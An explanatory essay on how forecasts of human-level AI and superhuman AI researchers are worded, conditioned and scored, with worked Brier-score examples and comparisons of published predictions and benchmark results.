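Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all forecast that SAR "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They linked the sentence to their fuller forecasts and compared several ways of estimating the date.

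| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The project's model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each benchmark point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
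| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

A median date in 2027 means at least a 50% chance that SAR arrives by the end of that year. Someone whose median was February would put the chance by the end of December much higher than 50%, while someone whose median was December would put it barely above 50%. Both could honestly write that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027. The average person in Kucharski's quiz took "likely" to mean 73%, and on the American word scale it starts at 55%.

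The authors gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, apparently the spread of their individual views. SAR should come no later than TED-AI, so an author at 65% should give SAR at least 65% by the same date. An author at 35% could give SAR 51% and still call it likely. The authors could therefore agree on the word "likely" while differing by at least 14 points.

Reporters then changed the word again. 凤凰网's article reported a forecast that SAR would "很可能" (very likely, or quite likely) come in 2027, but its headline said SAR "可能" (may) come next year. In English, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" refers to the early end of a range, so the headline would be accurate for an expert who gave 2027 a 5% chance. The headline also refers to superintelligence instead of an AI researcher,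 and superintelligence must be less likely to arrive before 2028.

The reader who replied to the project's clarification in January had anticipated this and suggested tying its words to a fixed scale like the one Sherman Kent wanted for the CIA.

### If nobody slows down

The condition attached to the November forecast also changes what it means. The chance that SAR really arrives in 2027 has two parts:

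chance of SAR = (chance of no slowdown × chance of SAR without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of SAR despite one)

Suppose an author gives SAR a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance of SAR is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. With the same estimates, SAR is "likely" if there is no slowdown but slightly less likely than not overall.

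A slowdown is a real possibility, partly because the authors follow their forecast by arguing that companies urgently need to pause or pace their work. If people listen, SAR may well not arrive in 2027, but the forecast could still have been a good one.

The condition is also vague. A chip shortage wouldn't count because it isn't deliberate, but a six-month safety review at one company might. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a different condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That rules out many ordinary delays that nobody would call a substantial slowdown. The change in condition could have affected the dates, but allowing more delays should make them later, so it can't explain why they moved earlier between August and November.

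Mowshowitz disagreed with the project and put SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He attached no condition to that number, though he added one when discussing 2028. If his figure allows for a slowdown, he might agree completely with the author in the example, who would say 45% allowing for a slowdown and 60% assuming none. If it doesn't, they differ by perhaps 15 points, a much smaller gap than the words "likely" and "unlikely" suggest.

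The February date also depends on AI really having sped up progress 1.7-fold, a figure that comes from METR's study of Anthropic. As 凤凰网 reports, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The February 2027 median therefore comes from a small fraction of the model's simulated futures, and it is too early if METR's guess is too high.

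### The missing fifth of LEAP's forecast

LEAP's AGI forecast shows how a heading can leave out a condition. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute explains the condition in its text, but its heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

To remove the condition, multiply each chance by 80%:

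| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057 or 2058, or slightly earlier if the yearly chance falls over that period. Saying that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 moves their forecast about seven years earlier.

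This calculation treats the published figures as one person's beliefs, but each figure is a separate median across the panel. The expert with the middle answer on whether AGI will happen may not have the middle answer on when. Two invented panels of three experts illustrate the problem. For simplicity, each expert's conditional chance rises from 50% to 75% over the 15 years after the conditional median.

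| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Middle unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 95%, 2050 | 80%, 2040 | 40%, 2060 | About 2052 |
| Panel B | 95%, 2060 | 80%, 2040 | 40%, 2050 | About 2062 |

Both panels would publish "80%, and 2050 if it happens". In both, the second expert's unconditional median is about 2047, and the third has none before 2100 because their probability only reaches 40%. The first expert's date is therefore the middle one, and it is ten years later in Panel B than in the other panel. LEAP could settle this by calculating each expert's unconditional median and taking the middle one. Until then, 2057 is a better reading than 2050, but it shouldn't be quoted as the panel's own forecast.

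### "A two-year timeline"

People who work on AI often shorten all this to a length of time, as in "she has a two-year timeline". Mowshowitz says the event is now typically some form of superintelligence, though it needn't be. The number could also mean the time to the speaker's modal year, to her median, or to the earliest date she thinks worth preparing for. Clara's timeline is one year by the mode and nearly four by the median, and she gives a 35% chance that the event happens in the next two years.

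Companies' forecasts also leave the probability unclear. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses what probability Anthropic attaches to its prediction. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but some of the company's statements sound less confident.

"50% by the end of 2028" makes clear which number the speaker means and is almost as short as "a two-year timeline". It still needs an event and any condition, as in "SAR, 50% by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down". Clara would do better to give two points, "20% by the end of 2027, 50% by August 2030", so that nobody mistakes her most likely year for the year by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening.

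## Scoring vague forecasts, and the cost of precise ones

Clara gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. After that date, anyone who accepts her definition can score her forecast. Scoring requires a probability and a verdict on whether the event happened. Forecasters call the process of reaching that verdict resolution. A vague forecast may have no probability and no clear way to reach a verdict.

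### One sentence, several scores

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a newspaper reports that "human-level AI is likely by 2027". On the American word scale, "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%, and the average person in Kucharski's quiz took it to mean 73%.

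| Meaning of "likely" | Score if human-level AI arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Which column applies depends on how the event is defined. By the end of 2027, an AI might match a typical person in most professions but still fold laundry worse than a shop assistant. The forecast would then be right by Müller and Bostrom's definition and wrong by AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. The same sentence could score anything from 0.04 to 0.64, even with correct arithmetic.

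A forecaster has a big advantage if she can decide afterwards what "likely" meant. If human-level AI arrives, she can say it meant 80% and score 0.04. If it doesn't, she can say it meant 55% and score 0.30. For an event with an even chance of happening, that averages 0.17, while nobody who commits to a number in advance can expect to do better than 0.25. A hostile critic who picks the number instead can give her an average of 0.42. If she can also choose the definition of human-level AI afterwards, she never has to score worse than 0.04.

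### Forecasts that failed, and forecasts nobody can settle

In an April 2024 interview, Musk forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. This forecast is relatively easy to settle. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks it as missed. The verdict is reasonable, since even in late 2026 people disagree about whether AI matches an ordinary person in all areas. If "probably" meant 71%, the average for "probable" in Kucharski's quiz, Musk's forecast scores 0.50.

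Even so, reports of the same interview give Musk ways to dispute how the forecast is scored. The Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) reports that the forecast depended on there being enough electricity and hardware. Musk also said in the interview that electricity supply was already constraining AI, so he could argue that the condition had never held and that nobody should score the forecast.

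The Ledger's record should also be read with caution. By September 2026 it had settled only five of its 11 forecasts and judged one of those correct, but it chose the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. It also uses AI models to check its verdicts, including Grok, which Musk's own company makes.

"AGI 2027" is harder to settle than a forecast with precise terms. The investor Nathan Benaich ends his yearly survey, the State of AI Report, with predictions for the next 12 months. In its public audit, the State of AI Report (2026) says that every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and that the wording is never edited afterwards. The report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions since 2018 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

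The rule works well when the authors follow it. In 2025 they predicted that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. AI agents did buy things for people, but the authors could not confirm either figure, so they recorded a miss. Vaguer predictions have been harder to score. In 2018 they predicted that deep learning would "dominate the discussion" without major alternatives appearing. A year later they called this partly right but said it was unclear how to evaluate it.

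Eight of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard making a rule about who is liable when an AI agent buys something. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?") that a year from now one person could say AGI has arrived and another that it is far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

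That is slightly too harsh, because the previous year's report, *2025年人工智能现状报告* (the State of AI Report 2025; Benaich, Norman and colleagues, 2025), did describe AGI, as machines that could match "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks". A grader could start from that description, though it is unclear how many tasks an AI could fail and still match the full range. The deadline is also awkward, because the report comes out in October and its authors will have to grade "AGI 2027" nearly three months before 2027 ends.

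Lee also gives the best defence of the prediction. Since nobody agrees on a definition, choosing one practically decides the answer, so leaving it open might be more honest. But an author who doubts that any one definition is right can give a date for each of two or three, which is just as modest and tells readers a lot more.

None of the predictions includes a probability, so the report's record is hard to judge even where its verdicts are clear. Its strict hit rate of 48% would be impressive if each event had a 10% chance and poor if each had a 90% chance. According to the report, most of its predictions are of unlikely events, which is believable, but readers have no figures to check this against.

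In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, some of them decades old.

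The comparison didn't produce a simple answer. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

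The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they said that an AI that completed eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted no system that had solved more than four by the end of 2025, and he forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. If Huang is the judge, "human-level AI is likely by 2027" is already correct and scores as low as 0.04. If Marcus is the judge and doesn't change his mind, it will score as high as 0.64.

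Writing the criteria down in advance helps only if they are demanding and clear. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI by three abilities, self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester announced that this stage had come and accused others of moving the goalposts. Forrester had kept its own criteria, but it was judging its own forecast, and "collaborating with humans and machines" is a low bar unless somebody specifies how well the AI has to do it.

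### Forecasts that people could score

At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom worked in AI and were fairly junior. Five questions asked for the best score any AI would reach on a particular benchmark by the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
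|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too optimistic about SWE-bench and much too cautious about Cybench. Readers can see this without knowing what the forecasters meant by "human level."

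Even these questions needed some judgement. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, which was tested on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have done better. Epoch AI had to raise the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review. On a question about AI companies' revenue, the forecasters' written reasons suggest that a few mistook annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) for the year's total.

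Four more questions asked for probabilities, so they can illustrate the Brier score. They concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for... | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cybersecurity, from low to medium? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| chemical, biological and nuclear threats, from medium to high? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| model autonomy, from low to medium? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
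| persuasion, from medium to high? | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The average score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, especially as OpenAI decided all the results. The persuasion question had a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but it had no rule for what to do if the measure disappeared, so the forecasts on it cannot be scored.

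The survey also asked about HLMI, and half of the forecasters expected it by 2030. Epoch AI describes HLMI as covering every task, "seemingly including robotics". But AI Futures Project, which ran the survey with AI Digest, defines it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. If AI masters office work but not plumbing by 2030, the two organisations could give opposite verdicts on the same answers.

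Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the scorable questions as those who expected it later. That isn't surprising, since some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores reveal much about human-level AI. A good record on the scorable questions is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about HLMI.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each of the scenario's numerical predictions. A pace of 100% means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and an update in July 2026 raised it to about 75%.

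The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. They preferred averaging by category, which is to their credit, since the other methods would have made their scenario look more accurate. The score for growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also depends on the comparison used. Growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the project's own model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

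Changing the starting point also affects the grade. A study published after the scenario led the project to lower its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of the year, AI had reached roughly the level the scenario assumed at the beginning, so progress looked far behind the prediction. The AI Futures Project thinks this grade is arguably too harsh, but because the scenario included numbers, readers can see exactly what is in dispute.

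### What is lost by rounding to words

The arithmetic of the Brier score shows what a misread forecast costs. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecast counts as *q*, the expected score is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the result, p × (1 − p), is the unavoidable penalty for uncertainty. The second, (q − p)², is the penalty for using the wrong number. Suppose a forecaster rightly believes that an event has a 60% chance and calls it "likely", and her reader takes that to mean 73%. The unavoidable part is 0.24, and the misreading adds 0.017.

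Rounding worsens scores less if everybody uses the same word scale. If a forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly over the American band for "likely" and a scorer treats each of them as 67.5%, the middle of the band, this worsens the average score by the band's width squared, divided by 12, or about 0.005. That is negligible for someone who scores 0.24, but it makes an excellent forecaster's average of 0.05 a tenth worse.

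This assumes that the forecaster can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. If she can't, the difference between her numbers is noise, and rounding loses no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large tournament on world politics into the ranges that common phrases imply. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the phrases that intelligence analysts are told to use.

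The loss varied among forecasters. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass killings, that the method discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Jeffrey Friedman added that precision improved accuracy especially on very rare events.

The experiment probably understates how much accuracy real verbal forecasts lose, because the researchers rounded numbers into fixed ranges and nobody had to guess what a word meant. But tournament questions resolve fairly soon, so forecasters get feedback that nobody can get on human-level AI. A forecaster who can tell 60% from 70% for next month's election may not be able to do so for AGI by 2035. The study is good evidence that numbers contain information in general, but it doesn't show that the second digit of an AI forecast does.

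### Why forecasters still prefer words

Mandel and Irwin cite studies that found people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. This makes sense if forecasters expect others to hold their forecasts against them. Readers need a number to decide what to do, but a forecaster may need the room that words give her to explain herself later.

Giving a number makes a forecaster's errors easier to see, as Benjamin Todd's record shows. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of them, generated by its AI, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. If either counts, his score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, and Todd himself calls the estimate "woefully off". Had he written "unlikely", he could now defend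 the forecast by saying that unlikely things sometimes happen. Many AI researchers also expected a longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

Numerical forecasts also helped him find out why he was wrong. He had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He concluded that he had picked a value between an old, slow trend and a newer, faster one. He had also treated progress on the test as a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says that his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes. He likely could not have found them if he had written only that scores would "probably rise a lot".

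Vague words don't always protect the person who uses them. Before the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the plan's chances as "fair". According to a footnote by Friedman and colleagues, General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, because he thought others had misunderstood the word.

Companies have another reason to be vague. "AGI has arrived" makes a better announcement than a score on a named test, and nobody can show that it is false. Huang and Brockman both have a commercial interest in such claims, since Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and Brockman sells AI. They may believe what they said, but they lose nothing by leaving AGI undefined.

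### The case against precise numbers

The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest knowledge nobody has, which is why British intelligence analysts avoid them. Mellers favours numbers but accepts that "false precision" can be a real concern.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the objection in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering information first. But when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, answering in numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

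For AI forecasts, this suggests that numbers do more harm to the person coming up with them than to the person reading them. The harm is greatest for a survey respondent who has never thought about HLMI but has to type a percentage anyway. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving a round number, since a reader learns nearly as much from "about 40%" as from "37%".

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that question wording can change even numerical forecasts enormously. It cites answers the institute collected in 2023 on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and gave the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was one in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

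Connacher Murphy, a researcher on the LEAP report, replied that the result mainly shows how hard it is to measure very low probabilities, rather than how wording affects forecasts in general. That seems right, because people who answer in percentages rarely go below 1%, so a percentage scale pushes tiny probabilities up, while a list of rare accidents may push them down. Forecasts of human-level AI are mostly between 10% and 90%, where the two formats should differ much less. The gap would widen again for a very unlikely event, such as HLMI arriving within the next six months.

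Words would only have hidden this problem, because a British analyst would call both a 5% chance and a one in 15 million chance that humanity won't survive the century a "remote chance". The Brier score doesn't help much either. If humanity survives the century, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and the other scores almost exactly 0. A single bad forecast on any other subject would outweigh that difference.

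The most serious objection to precise definitions is that they can fail to capture what people care about. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is easy to check, and it is a fair test of his advice about training. But he forecast that software would read scans better than radiologists, and hospitals could employ more radiologists even if it did. The Ledger may well be right that he was wrong, but headcount does not measure how well software reads scans.

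Benchmarks have the same weakness. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so an AI could beat human experts on them, as one did in 2025, long before it could do the experts' jobs. As a forecaster specifies the test more exactly, the forecast becomes more about passing that test and less about reaching human-level AI.

### Three ways to settle the outcome

To give a forecast of human-level AI a clear outcome, forecasters can write fixed criteria, let a panel decide whether it has happened, or replace the event with a set of narrower milestones.

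| Method | Example | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | *A Definition of AGI*, which scores AI on ten kinds of mental ability | The criteria match what readers care about | The world changes in a way the authors did not foresee |
| A panel's verdict | LEAP's vote on whether AGI exists | Experts mostly agree about what they see | Forecasters have to guess how strict the panel will be |
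| A bundle of milestones | Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | The milestones are varied and easy to check | Nobody has agreed how to combine them |

Forecasts with fixed criteria are the easiest to score, as long as the criteria cover details that seem trivial in advance. A question about ARC-AGI-3 would now have to specify whether the AI may keep its reasoning between requests, since that alone moved Astra's score by 37 points. The criteria also need a pass mark. *A Definition of AGI* measures AI against a well-educated adult, but a forecaster would still have to say whether a score of 95% is enough if the missing 5% is the ability to remember what happened last week.

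A panel can deal with surprises. If the persuasion question had gone to a panel, its members could still have judged how persuasive the models had become, even though OpenAI had dropped its rating. A panel is also less likely than the forecaster to grade in the forecaster's favour, and many of the verdicts above are the forecasters' own, including those of Marcus, Forrester, the AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report. The drawback is that a forecast of a panel's verdict is partly a forecast of opinion, and opinion about AGI was badly split in September 2026.

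A bundle of ten separate tasks shows early on which abilities have arrived, whereas a single question about AGI gives no information until somebody announces it. But the rule for combining the tasks can change the forecast a lot. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of completing each of Marcus and Brundage's tasks by some date. The chance that it completes at least eight is only about 38% if the tasks are independent, but 70% if one breakthrough would solve them all at once. A person can therefore reasonably think that each task is likely to be completed but that eight of them are not. The AI Futures Project's grades also depend on how results are combined, ranging from 58% to 84% for the same set of predictions.

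For "AI will probably surpass human intelligence by 2030", a bundle of tasks seems the best of the three, with a panel to settle cases that the wording didn't anticipate. Fixed criteria are best for each task in the bundle, because there is less room to argue about what a single task means. The forecaster would have to publish the tasks, the pass mark and the panel's members along with her probabilities. That would take about a page, which is too long for a headline, but she would only need to write it once and could then update the probabilities.
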